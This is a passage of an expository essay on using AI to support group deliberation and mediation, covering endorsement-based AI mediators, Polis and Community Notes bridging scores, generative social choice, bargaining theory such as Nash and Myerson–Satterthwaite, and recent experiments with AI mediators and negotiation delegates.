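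People who write alone feel less pressure to say what others want to hear, but the paper concedes that they also miss the chance to build trust and empathy. It does not settle whether a group needs that trust to carry out what it has agreed.

This is a good answer to the charge that an AI mediator must hide disagreement, but a less convincing defence of the version they tested, which learned to maximise endorsement and typically wrote about what "we believe". Saying very little may be the safest way to win endorsement, and the developers worry that large groups would get short, bland statements for this reason. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes that every draft include a line naming the conflicts it leaves unresolved, and that members be able to challenge any clause that misrepresents them. These proposals still need testing.

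### Preparing people to argue with each other

An AI can also help people prepare for a discussion that they then hold without it, which avoids much of Palomo Hernández's objection. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, using a randomised trial with 1,173 people in the United States, in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies in a live text chat: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public.

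Before the chat, a third of the groups spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their views. It prompted people to separate what they knew from what they assumed, and to imagine how an opponent might reason, without pushing them to change their minds. Another third answered much the same questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

Groups that had talked to the chatbot later had better discussions. On a standard index that measures things like justifying a position and respecting counterarguments, they scored 0.31 standard deviations above the video groups and 0.27 above those who had reflected alone. The first difference means that about 62 per cent of the chatbot groups did better than the typical video group. Reflecting alone produced no detectable improvement over the video, so the benefit seems to depend on having something that asks follow-up questions.

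The benefit was mainly in groups with both supporters and opponents of the policy, where the gain over the video was 0.38. When everyone started on the same side, the chatbot made no clear difference. Its effect on attitudes was small and mostly brief. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported slightly more empathy for the other side than people who had reflected alone. After the discussion, the three conditions were similar on most measures. Overall, people changed their minds by about the same amount in all three, though more of the change came before the discussion among chatbot users.

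The scoring may also be biased. The same language model ran the chatbot and graded the messages, so it might have given higher grades to the kind of argument it had coached people to make. Li and colleagues compared its grades with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages, and they report good agreement. Grades from independent human judges for all the discussions would be stronger evidence.

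Other evidence on AI-run discussions is less direct. Tessler, Evans and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gelauff and others, who found that participants on a Stanford platform rated discussions with an automated moderator about as highly as those with a human one. The moderator's job was to manage the conversation, which can go well without participants reaching agreement.

### What an endorsement leaves unsettled

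Even a statement that everybody sincerely endorses may leave their conflict of interest unresolved. Suppose five households, three by the river and two up the hill, want a flood wall that costs 50,000. All five could endorse a statement that the street needs protection and that everyone should pay a fair share, but still disagree about how much each should pay. The households by the river may think a fair share is 10,000 each, while those on the hill think 2,000 is generous. If the hill households pay 2,000 each, the other three would have to pay the remaining 46,000, or more than 15,000 each.

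A joint statement about safety would not stop the two firms in the earlier example from racing either, since it leaves their payoffs unchanged. It might help more once a fine of 2 has turned the race into a stag hunt, because it could raise each firm's confidence that its rival will hold back from, say, 40 to 60 per cent, past the break-even point. But a firm that secretly plans to race also has a reason to sign, since it gets 2 if its rival holds back and only 1 if its rival races.

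An AI mediator is most useful where people have misjudged what the others think, or where they want much the same thing but can't find the words for it. Some of the questions in the UK trials involved conflicts of interest. A higher minimum wage, for example, is good for some people and expensive for others. But nobody's wages depended on the outcome, so participants had little reason to hold out for a better deal or misrepresent their views.

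Tessler, Evans and colleagues say that the machine relies on people being sincere, and they ask whether participants would still act in good faith if the political stakes were real. They suggest that in a high-stakes negotiation AI mediation might serve only as a first phase, after which existing methods would settle the details, including the whole bill in the case of the five households.

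## Can AI turn the views of thousands of people into a usable result?

If 1,000 residents each spoke for three minutes about a flood wall, the meeting would last 50 hours. The Habermas Machine was tested in groups of about five, so the trials don't show whether a similar process could work for a whole town. James Fishkin, an American political scientist, described the underlying problem as a trilemma between three democratic goals: wide participation, an equal say for everyone, and deliberation (thinking an issue through before deciding). Achieving two of these usually makes the third harder.

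Tessler, Evans and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with familiar institutions. An election is open to all and counts every vote equally, but voters don't have to discuss the issues or even think about them. Online forums offer participation and discussion, but well-organised groups can dominate them. A deliberative poll brings together a representative sample of people to discuss a question on equal terms. These polls take so much organising that they typically involve 200 to 500 people, according to Zaghouani, which leaves everyone else out of the discussion.

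*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) argues that software could ease the trade-off because each extra participant would add little to the cost. A program could prompt people to reflect, summarise thousands of contributions and keep the discussion civil, which would otherwise take a large staff. But *Habermolt* (2026), which argues for AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf, points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion moves on.

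An open invitation doesn't guarantee equality either, because many people struggle with official language. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, describes iDem, an EU-funded project that uses language models to simplify texts for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. The project found that 92 to 96 per cent of sentences in documents from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying. Simplifying such documents could help more people take part, but those who rely on a simplified text are the least able to spot a mistake in it.

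### Polis and support across groups

Polis is open-source software for consulting large groups. Its designers had in mind the protests in Iran in 2009 and 2010 and the Occupy Wall Street movement, according to Participedia's *Polis* (2023), and they released the code in 2016 after requests from Taiwan's government. Participants write short statements about a question and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's statements, but they can't reply to one another.

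The votes form a large table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Few people vote on every statement, so most cells are empty and the software estimates the missing votes. It then places people who vote alike close together on a flat map and divides everyone into groups, all without needing a language model.

Polis ranks statements by a score called group-informed consensus. For each group, the software calculates (agreements + 1)/(votes + 2), then multiplies the results across groups. The added 1 and 2 keep a few early votes from having too much effect. A group that has not voted counts as 50 per cent in favour, and a single agreement raises this to 67 per cent instead of 100.

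Suppose 400 people fall into two groups, and everyone votes on two statements, X and Y.

| | Group A (300 people) | Group B (100 people) | Total support | Polis score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 285 agree | 10 agree | 74% | 0.10 |
| Y | 180 agree | 60 agree | 60% | 0.36 |

X's score is 286/302 × 11/102, or about 0.95 × 0.11. Y's is 181/302 × 61/102, or about 0.60 × 0.60. X has more supporters, but nearly all of them are in group A, so Y scores much higher. This is an example of bridging, which ranks content by its support across opposed groups instead of its total support. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that even one small group united against a statement can keep the statement's score low. X may still be the better policy, since the score doesn't measure whether a proposal is wise or affordable.

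The score also depends on how the software draws the groups, as the project acknowledges. Suppose it divides a town according to people's views on taxes. A statement with strong support in both groups will look like common ground, even if nearly every tenant in the town opposes it. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Structure of Bridging* that a single division can miss important conflicts like this one.

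One proposal is to treat every statement as a possible dividing line. To score statement X, the software would take another statement, such as one about rents, and check how much support X has both among people who agree with that statement and among people who don't. It would repeat this for the other statements and average the results. One version of the score in effect measures how often X's supporters disagree with each other about the other statements. In tests on French election data and Polis votes, the new scores were much more robust to missing votes than Polis's own.

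Multiplying the groups' support can also give a higher score to a statement that most of the larger group doesn't support. Suppose 60 of 100 people back a statement, and the groups have 70 and 30 members. If 42 people in the larger group and 18 in the smaller one back it, support is 60 per cent in each, and the product is 0.36 (leaving out the added 1 and 2). If 30 people in each group back it, the product rises to 0.43, although support in the larger group falls to 43 per cent. Remesh, a similar platform that the United Nations has used in Libya, scores a statement by its lowest level of support in any group, which favours the first case. The choice may not matter much in practice. In the Polis data that *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) analysed, which had two main groups, the lower of the two agreement rates closely tracked the product.

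### Community Notes

Community Notes, a fact-checking system on the social network X, uses bridging without dividing people into groups. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X used to go by majority rule, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), but replaced it with a bridging algorithm. *Community Notes by X* explains that the algorithm models each rating as the sum of four terms:

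predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, i(rater) adjusts for some people rating more generously than others, and i(note) measures how helpful people find the note in general. The two f terms are positions on a scale that the software estimates from past ratings, without asking anyone about their politics. The product of the f terms is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating, and negative when they are on opposite sides, which lowers it. Because this product accounts for partisan enthusiasm, i(note) reflects the approval that remains.

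For example, suppose μ is 0.3, i(rater) is 0 for everyone, and each rater is at either +1 or −1 on the scale. A partisan note has an i(note) of 0.2 and an f(note) of 0.5, so it gets a rating of 1 from its own side and 0 from the other. If 90 of its 100 raters are on its own side, its average rating is 0.9. A second note has an i(note) of 0.4 and an f(note) of 0, so it averages 0.7 on both sides. The partisan note has the higher average, but the second note has the higher i(note), which mainly determines whether X shows a note to the public.

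The system operates on a far larger scale than any citizens' assembly. By October 2024, contributors had written more than 1.28 million notes and submitted 78.8 million ratings, about 60 per note. In *Birdwatch* (2022), Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues at Twitter (now X) tested an early version. In a survey experiment, notes chosen by bridging did better than notes chosen by average rating. On Twitter, people who saw the chosen notes were significantly less likely to share the posts they were attached to. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* cites evidence that people are more likely to delete a post once a note appears on it.

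Many accurate notes never appear, however. *Community Notes* (2025) cites a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74 per cent of accurate notes on election misinformation failed to win enough agreement. When the two sides disagree about a fact, a correct note can fail to win agreement from both, just as a partisan one can. Agreement also takes time, and *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) concludes that the system does less to stop misinformation in its early stages, possibly because the algorithm needs too many votes.

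Organised groups can also interfere without using fake accounts. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a note that earned "helpful" status in about three hours. The person whose post it corrected then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to vote it down, and about a day later it had lost that status.

Bridging scores can also help identify statements that people on both sides of a war might accept. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes work with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders in which researchers first selected statements whose support was above a threshold in every demographic group. With many groups, one low and possibly mistaken prediction can rule out a statement that bridges the main divide, so the researchers also added statements that did well under the Community Notes formula.

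### Several statements instead of one

Polis and Community Notes can only rank what people have already written. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, also use a language model to write new statements. They point to the 2016 Brexit referendum, which offered voters two options and nothing in between. They aim to produce a short list, or slate, of statements that represents each view in proportion to how many people hold it.

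The method needs a model that can predict how a given person would rate any statement, and can write a statement that a given number of people in a group would rate as highly as possible. Suppose 100 people need a slate of five statements. The model first looks for a statement that at least 20 of them would like a lot. The software assigns it to the 20 people predicted to like it most, then repeats the process with the remaining 80 until everyone has a statement.

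Fish and colleagues prove that the slate will be representative in a particular sense if the model's answers are perfect. With 100 people and five statements, there is one statement for every 20 people. If any 20 people would all rate some possible statement "excellent" or better, at least one of them must be assigned a statement that he or she rates that highly. This rule applies to every such group of 20, so if 40 people would all rate the same statement "excellent", no more than 19 of them can be assigned a statement they rate lower, and at least 21 must be assigned one they rate "excellent" or better.

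To test the method, Fish and colleagues surveyed 100 US residents about abortion in August 2024 and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to produce five statements. Three supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but favoured keeping it legal in cases of special hardship. Another 100 people rated the statements, and the researchers assigned 20 of them to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Of these raters, 84 said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented.

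A much simpler method did nearly as well. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the survey answers and just asked for five statements, 78 people gave their statement one of the top two ratings. The average rating was 5.15 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 5.31 for the full method. Matching people to statements they had already rated highly raised both methods' scores. The full method's clearest advantage was that it overlooked fewer people. The largest group that could have agreed on a better statement from the other method's slate had five members under the full method and nine under the simple one, both well below the 20 needed to break the guarantee.

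The model's predictions were off by a little less than one point on the seven-point scale, on average. When two ratings differed, the model put them in the right order 87 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was poor at working out which people might agree with one another, so the researchers used clustering software for that. GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might do better at both tasks.

The method should work with far more people. The answers of an entire city may not fit into a language model's input, but Fish and colleagues show that a random sample is enough if opinions have some structure. The required sample size does not depend on the size of the population, but their formula requires a sample at least 16 times as large to double the number of statements in the slate.

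Slates can also mislead by giving every view the same amount of space. If nine people hold one opinion and one person holds the opposite, two statements of equal length will make the group look evenly split. In *Generative Social Choice: The Next Generation*, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025) give each opinion a share of the words proportional to its support, so the majority here would get 90 per cent. They also prove a weaker guarantee that holds when the model makes mistakes. Their system did better than four alternatives on drug reviews and on comments by 41 people from an earlier Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky. However, the researchers scored the results using GPT-4o's predictions of people's ratings instead of real ratings, and their two ways of getting these predictions agreed only weakly.

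When a group needs a single statement, the Habermas Machine picks one using the Schulze method. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method gives a majority too much power. If a language model writes 99 interchangeable neutral drafts and one that insults a minority, the insulting draft wins if slightly more than half the voters prefer it. The paper proposes giving every group of voters a veto in proportion to its size. For example, 30 per cent of the voters can block a draft if they all prefer more than 70 per cent of the possible drafts to it. The insulted minority prefers 99 per cent of the drafts to the insulting one, so it could block that draft even with only 2 per cent of the voters. The researchers have tested the rule only on simulated people generated by ChatGPT.

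### A thousand people at a hundred tables

Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest using the Habermas Machine in stages, an approach that is still untested. They imagine 1,000 residents at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then look for common ground among ten tables at a time, and finally combine the ten results. Residents could inspect the statements from every stage to see where an idea disappeared.

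Working in stages could distort the result, much as constituencies can distort an election. If the majority got its way at every stage, a view could prevail with the support of six of the ten people at a table, at six of the ten tables in a cluster, in six of the ten clusters. Those 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people would outweigh the other 784. Seating people at random makes this extreme case very unlikely, and the Habermas Machine also gives minorities some weight. But a concern that one person raises at each table could easily disappear in the first round, even though 100 people share it.

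### Checking a summary of 1,000 opinions

Anyone who has the voting data can recalculate a Polis score. A written summary of 1,000 opinions is harder to check because few people will read them all to see what it left out or made up. Reading 50 at random would probably reveal a common point that the summary omitted, but could easily miss one made by a small minority. If 100 people had made the point, the chance of missing it would be less than 1 per cent. If only ten had made it, the chance would be about 60 per cent.

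Software could help people check an AI's summary of their contributions. Zaghouani proposes linking each clause of the summary to the contributions it came from. Similar wording doesn't prove that a contribution had any influence, so the system would remove the supposed source and write the summary again to see whether the clause changed. Participants could then ask what became of their own comments. Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest using a second AI to criticise the summary. They cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and others in which AI criticism helped people find more flaws in summaries. Anyone relying on a second AI should check that it doesn't overlook the same things as the first.

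Fish and colleagues would have participants do the final check by voting on the AI's slate alongside statements that other participants had written. If 20 people in the earlier example all preferred a participant's statement to the one representing them on the slate, by a clear enough margin to break the guarantee, the organisers would reject the slate. They could then run the process again or choose from the statements people had voted on. The vote would catch a serious failure of representation even if the model's predictions were wrong, but it takes more of the participants' time.

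### Did any policy change?

The best-known case is in Taiwan. In 2015 vTaiwan, a consultation process set up by civic technologists and the government, used Polis to ask how the country should regulate Uber. Blair and colleagues say Polis informed national ridesharing policy. The process also included meetings with Uber and taxi drivers, so it is hard to tell how much the Polis votes alone affected the policy.

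The Taiwanese organisers have also used a demanding test for rough consensus. With two groups, a statement needs votes equal to the size of the larger group plus half the smaller one. In the earlier example, that would be 350 of the 400 people, far more than the 240 who backed Y.

Bowling Green and the surrounding county held a Polis consultation about the area's future in early 2025. Nearly 8,000 people took part and cast more than a million votes. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, used an AI tool called Sensemaker to sort the statements by topic and summarise where people agreed. California launched a programme called Engaged California in February 2025, and its first topic was recovery from the Los Angeles wildfires. The citizens' assembly in Seoul is a more recent example.

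Organisers can report how many people took part as soon as a consultation closes, but its effect on policy is much harder to establish. That requires comparing what officials had planned beforehand with what they did afterwards. Bridging makes this harder because it ranks proposals that both sides already support highest, and officials might have adopted many of those anyway. A city that dropped or reversed a plan because of the results would be much better evidence of an effect.

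## Can an AI mediator help opposing sides reach a better deal?

A consultation can show which proposals a town would support, but two people in a dispute need exact terms that each prefers to walking away. A mediator is a third party that helps others agree but cannot impose an outcome. A good mediator can calm an argument and also find terms that both sides prefer to the obvious compromise.

### Trading across issues

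Suppose a buyer orders a basketball shirt online, thinks the seller sent the wrong one, and posts an angry review. She wants a refund and wants to leave the review up, while the seller wants to keep the money and have the review taken down. Each divides 100 points between the two issues to show how much each matters to them. The buyer gives 70 to the refund and 30 to the review, and the seller does the reverse.

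They could split both issues, with a half refund and a review half as harsh. The buyer would get 35 + 15 = 50 points and the seller 15 + 35 = 50. If they instead trade a full refund for removing the review, each gets 70. The total rises from 100 to 140 because each side gives up what it cares about less. If both had given 70 points to the refund, every split of the two issues would total 100, so a trade would not raise the total.

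Such trades are easy to miss. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites Bazerman and Neale's 1992 survey of negotiators' biases. One is the "fixed pie" assumption that whatever one side gains, the other must lose. Another is a tendency to think less of an offer because the opponent made it. A mediator can help with both by asking each side privately which issue matters more, then proposing the swap as its own idea.

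### Choosing among possible deals

There are often several deals that both sides prefer to none, so a mediator needs some way to choose. John Nash proposed one in 1950, now called the Nash bargaining solution. For each possible deal, work out how much each side gains compared with no deal, multiply the two gains, and pick the deal with the highest product. If no deal is worth 0 to both sides, the shirt dispute looks like this:

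| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, review stays up | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Split both issues | 50 | 50 | 100 | 2,500 |
| Full refund, softer review | 85 | 35 | 120 | 2,975 |
| Full refund, review removed | 70 | 70 | 140 | 4,900 |

The swap also has the highest total, but adding scores favours whoever uses the larger scale. If the buyer scored her preferences out of 1,000, giving her everything would total 1,000 and the swap only 770. The swap would still have the highest product, because changing one side's scale multiplies every product by the same amount.

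The result depends on what each side can get without a deal. Suppose the buyer's bank might reverse the payment, which makes walking away worth 64 points to her. The swap now gains her only 6 points and the seller 70, for a product of 420. The highest product, 18 × 42 = 756, comes from a deal in which she gets her refund and keeps a toned-down version of the review. That deal leaves her with 82 points and the seller with 42. Nash's rule therefore gives more to the side that needs the deal less, which may or may not be fair.

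It also gives her a reason to tell the mediator that her bank will help when it won't. She can also gain by lying about her priorities. If walking away is worth nothing to her, the seller is honest, and she claims that the refund is worth 40 and the review 60, the rule lets her keep a sixth of the review on top of the refund. Her true score rises from 70 to 75, and the seller's falls from 70 to about 58.

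### Why no mediator can get every deal

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that under certain conditions, no way of bargaining produces a sale every time a buyer values an item more than its seller does. Their theorem covers one seller with one item and one possible buyer. Each knows what the item is worth to them, but knows only how likely the other's possible values are. The two values are independent and can fall anywhere within ranges that overlap, so a sale might or might not make sense. Both people care only about their own average gain and bargain as well as they can. Either can refuse to take part, and no outsider puts in money.

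The proof already covers a mediator that keeps what each side tells it secret. Such a mediator could reproduce the result of any haggling between two people by asking each what the item is truly worth to them, working out how each would have haggled, and carrying out the result. Neither would gain by lying to the mediator, because if pretending to have a different value helped, they would already have done so when haggling. So it is enough to show that no such mediator can secure every worthwhile sale, and this applies equally to a mediator that runs on a language model.

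In the bicycle example, Ada will sell for anything above 100 and Ben will pay up to 160. A mediator could keep both honest by charging Ben 100, the lowest limit he could have stated and still bought the bicycle, and paying Ada 160, the highest limit she could have stated and still sold it. Neither can get a better price by lying. But Ada receives 60 more than Ben pays, so somebody else has to supply the difference, which equals their entire joint gain.

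Suppose an item's value to each person is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, without such a subsidy, the best feasible procedure produces a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 25. In a simple game that can achieve this, both people name a price at the same time and trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is higher. If the item is worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 52, the buyer offers about 48, and they miss a deal that would have gained them 20 in total. If it is worth 70 to the buyer instead, he offers 55 and they trade at about 53.

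With these values, half of all pairs would gain from trading, but only about 28 per cent of all pairs trade under the best procedure, according to *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (Crawford, 2015). The missed trades are the ones that would have gained the least, so the procedure still secures about 84 per cent of the possible gains.

Traders do much worse with a broker who wants to maximize profit. If they can deal only through the broker, the most profitable rule is to allow a sale only when the buyer values the item at least 50 more than the seller does. This rule secures half the possible gains, and the broker keeps part of that half. The owner of a popular AI mediator might be in this position, so it matters who runs the service and how they charge for it.

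### What an AI mediator could change

The 84 per cent figure is based on the assumption that people bargain exactly as the theory predicts. Crawford considers traders who treat the other side's offers as random. In the midpoint game they push too hard, and trade only when their values differ by at least 50. A mediator could instead ask both sides for their true values and announce a fixed rule that a sale happens whenever the reports differ by at least 25. These traders would then have no reason to lie, and the necessary gap would fall to 25. But people who expect the other side to push too hard become more accommodating and trade at a gap of only about 17 in the midpoint game, so the new rule would leave them worse off. A mediator would therefore need to know how its users think before choosing a procedure.

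It might also change the conditions behind the theorem. The economics paper *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists several known ways around the result. It cites work showing that the lost gains shrink towards zero as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so software that finds Ada more buyers could help more than software that talks to Ben more skilfully. Trade can also be efficient when large gains are likely and a third party covers any budget shortfall.

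Better evidence would also help. If receipts and recent sale prices convince everyone that Ada will accept 110 and Ben will pay at least 120, a price of 115 works and neither has to reveal anything more. An AI could gather and check such evidence cheaply, but it can't remove the temptation to bluff about whatever remains private.

Most disputes involve more than a price. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, notes that economists have done little work on negotiations that combine several issues, payments and private information about each issue. We can therefore infer little from the 84 per cent figure about the shirt dispute, where a mediator may help most by finding the swap.

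### An experiment with angry customers

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested this with a more complicated version of the shirt dispute. The buyer and seller had each posted a bad review of the other, and they argued by text about the refund, the two reviews and who should apologise. The researchers recruited 164 people online to play the seller. Each divided 100 points among the issues to show what they wanted, and could earn up to $3 for getting it, on top of a $3.50 fee.

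OpenAI's GPT-4o played the buyer, with the same priorities every time. In earlier versions with two human players, talks usually broke down when the seller responded angrily to the buyer's anger, but many human buyers never got angry. Using an AI buyer made it easier to create disputes that needed a mediator.

Some sellers had an AI mediator, some had a human one and some had none. The 50 human mediators were also online recruits with no professional role. If the two sides settled, these mediators earned a bonus of $1.50 to $3, depending on how much of the potential joint gain the deal achieved. The AI had the same instructions as the humans, which were to let people settle the dispute themselves if possible and step in if, for example, they became hostile or got stuck. A small version of GPT-5 read each new message and rated the need to step in from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, the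 full GPT-5 wrote a message. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away.

Both kinds of mediator could see how each side had divided its points, a large advantage that removes the private-information problem at the centre of Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) tested AI agents in 30 simulated markets. An AI mediator with full information about what everything was worth to both agents came close to the largest possible total gain. When the mediator had little information or only rough information, the agents did better by talking to each other, because they could learn as they went. The mediator and the agents also had different instructions, so information may not explain the whole difference. Still, a mediator that must rely on what angry people choose to reveal could do much worse than the one in Hale and Gratch's experiment.

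The buyer or the seller walked away in 47.3 per cent of disputes with an AI mediator, 54.2 per cent with no mediator and 58.0 per cent with a human one. Differences this large would arise by chance about half the time. With 50 to 59 disputes in each group, the true walkaway rate with an AI mediator could plausibly be anywhere from 8 points higher than with a human one to 30 points lower. The experiment therefore does not show that an AI mediator helps people settle.

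### Were the deals better?

Hale and Gratch also added up the points the two sides scored, and asked whether the AI did better when there was more to gain from a trade. They measured the potential gain by comparing the two sides' priorities, on a scale from 0 (identical priorities) to 1 (each side cares only about things that don't matter to the other). The buyer and seller who split their points 70–30 and 30–70 would be at about 0.28.

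The AI's advantage over the human mediators grew as the potential for trades rose, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056). The pattern was significant for the sellers' points but not for the buyer's. Walking away scored zero, so a higher total could mean better deals or just more deals.

The scenario may have made trades hard to find. Both sides cared most about the refund, which the AI buyer gave 57 points and sellers gave an average of 39. By Hale and Gratch's formula, a seller with average priorities would have a potential of only about 0.08. A dispute in which the two sides' priorities differed more would be a better test. Sellers' priorities were also somewhat unstable. When they stated them again afterwards, their answers correlated only moderately with their original ones.

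The difference in what the mediators did was much clearer. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38 per cent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 per cent for the humans. In one case it offered a choice between returning the shirt for a full refund and keeping it for a partial one, with both sides updating their reviews. A typical human mediator told both sides they would have to compromise, without suggesting how. This fits the idea that the AI was better at finding trades, but the experiment can't show that its suggestions caused the higher scores.

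If an AI mediator suggests terms confidently, someone who is tired of arguing may accept them without asking whether better ones exist. Mediators disagree about whether they should suggest solutions or only help people talk, and Hale and Gratch warn that an AI must not impose a settlement.

### Did the AI calm people down?

Negative emotion in sellers' messages, scored from 0 to 1, fell from an average of 0.24 before the AI mediator spoke to 0.18 afterwards. The researchers found no significant fall after human mediators spoke, or after the points in unmediated chats that GPT-5 mini marked as places where it would have stepped in. Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after the AI mediator spoke, but the difference between the three conditions was not significant.

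These scores come from another language model, GPT-4.1. Its ratings of anger correlated moderately with those of human readers (0.58), but its ratings of sadness (0.10) and fear (0.03) barely did. The combined score for negative emotion includes all three. On anger alone, which the model judged best, the difference between conditions was not quite significant.

Less visible anger also may not mean better mediation. Hale and Gratch cite a survey in which most professional mediators said they encourage people to express emotion freely, since anger can reveal what someone really cares about. The sellers in this experiment had lost nothing and were arguing with a machine, so their anger may have been easier to soothe than that of a customer who had lost money.

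### Preparing each side separately

Professional mediators often meet each party before a joint session to find out what they want and help them think about what they could give up. These discussions take time, and many mediators skip them. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34 per cent skipped such substantive discussions in civil cases and 61 per cent in family cases.

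Bergen and Kraus built a chatbot for this stage and compared it with human mediators they describe as professional. They asked 38 students to prepare for a dispute with two fictional flatmates over chores, guests and quiet hours. Twenty students talked to the chatbot for 8 to 10 minutes, and 18 talked to a human mediator. One part of the chatbot estimated the student's priorities and attitudes, another asked questions, and a third checked each message before the student saw it. A final part wrote a report for the mediator who would run the joint session.

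Trust in the mediator rose by about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale in both groups, and confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose slightly more. The chatbot estimated students' priorities and attitudes more accurately than the professional mediators did, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95. This is promising for a tool that has to find trades, but the groups were too small to show that the chatbot was as good as the professionals overall.

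The chatbot was too agreeable. About 37 per cent of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 19 per cent of the human mediators' messages. Afterwards, students who had used the chatbot rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who had talked to a human rated them as less important. This could undermine a negotiation, because people who care more about every issue are less willing to make concessions.

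Bergen and Kraus then told the chatbot to challenge vague answers and ask what would happen if the flatmates disagreed. With another 22 students, the share of its messages that were affirming fell to 17 per cent. Students still became more confident about negotiating, but the rise in trust was no longer significant. People may prefer a mediator that agrees with them to one that prepares them well. None of the students went on to negotiate, so the study doesn't show whether either kind of preparation leads to a better deal.

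Some specialists think that AI should stay in this supporting role. *Why AI May Be Your Best Negotiation and Mediation Coach*, published by the University of Missouri School of Law, recommends AI for preparation and reflection but cautions against using it as a mediator, because mediation requires emotional intelligence, discretion and legitimacy. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* (2026) also considers AI most promising where it complements human judgement. Hale and Gratch's results give some reason to doubt the objection about emotional intelligence, but the participants in their experiment had no secrets to protect and did not have to live with the settlement.

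### When a mediator should stay quiet

Many disputes involve more than two parties, and studying them with human participants is slow and expensive. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) instead simulated six cases from Harvard Law School's negotiation training materials, such as a contract negotiation between a drug company and a health insurer. Claude Sonnet 4 played every party, and GPT-4.1 played the mediator. One version of the mediator had simple instructions, while the other looked for problems such as misunderstandings and anger before choosing a strategy.

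Another copy of GPT-4.1 scored how much the parties agreed at each stage. The table shows the average rise in agreement, in percentage points, between the first and last ten turns. Each average is based on 30 conversations.

| How the parties behaved | No mediator | Simple mediator | Strategic mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing | 6.8 | 7.0 | 10.7 |
| No set style | 11.4 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5 | 14.3 | 13.3 |
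| Accommodating | 18.7 | 20.1 | 22.6 |

Agreement rose by about 4 points more with the strategic mediator than with no mediator, whether the parties were competing or accommodating. This was a larger proportional gain for the competing parties, because their agreement rose so little without help. When the parties put off difficult topics and settled the easy ones first, agreement rose less with either mediator than with none. Liu and colleagues suggest that frequent interventions can disrupt a consensus that is already forming. An AI mediator would need to learn to notice this and wait, as a human mediator might.

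Two sides can agree more without reaching a better deal. If the buyer and seller in the shirt dispute split both issues, they would agree completely but still miss 40 points of joint gains. Language models playing people may also give way more or less readily than people do.

In the simulations, GPT-4.1 rated each of the mediator's messages for how well it dealt with the problem at hand, but these ratings had almost no relationship with whether agreement then improved. Liu and colleagues think this is because good mediation sometimes brings hidden disagreements into the open before it resolves them. The ratings may also reward messages that sound wise. This result is a warning for research that judges mediators only by ratings of their messages. Hale and Gratch cite earlier work in which outside readers preferred an AI's messages to those of novice mediators, but the AI had written them for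 disputes that were already over, so the people in those disputes could not respond.

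## What happens when AI agents bargain for people?

Unlike a mediator, which helps people who are doing their own bargaining, a delegate bargains in place of the person or company it represents, who need not be present. According to MIT Sloan (2026), AI agents already handle supplier deals for Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone. Walmart's system negotiates with more suppliers than its human staff could deal with one by one.

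Suppose Mei works nights, and her upstairs neighbour Tom plays the drums in the afternoon while she is trying to sleep. Mei's AI delegate interviews her to find out which hours matter most and what she would give up for quiet. It trades offers with Tom's delegate and returns with a proposal, such as that Tom doesn't drum before 5 pm and Mei pays him 25 a week. Mei can accept it, reject it or tell the delegate what it got wrong. She might also let it sign small deals without asking her.

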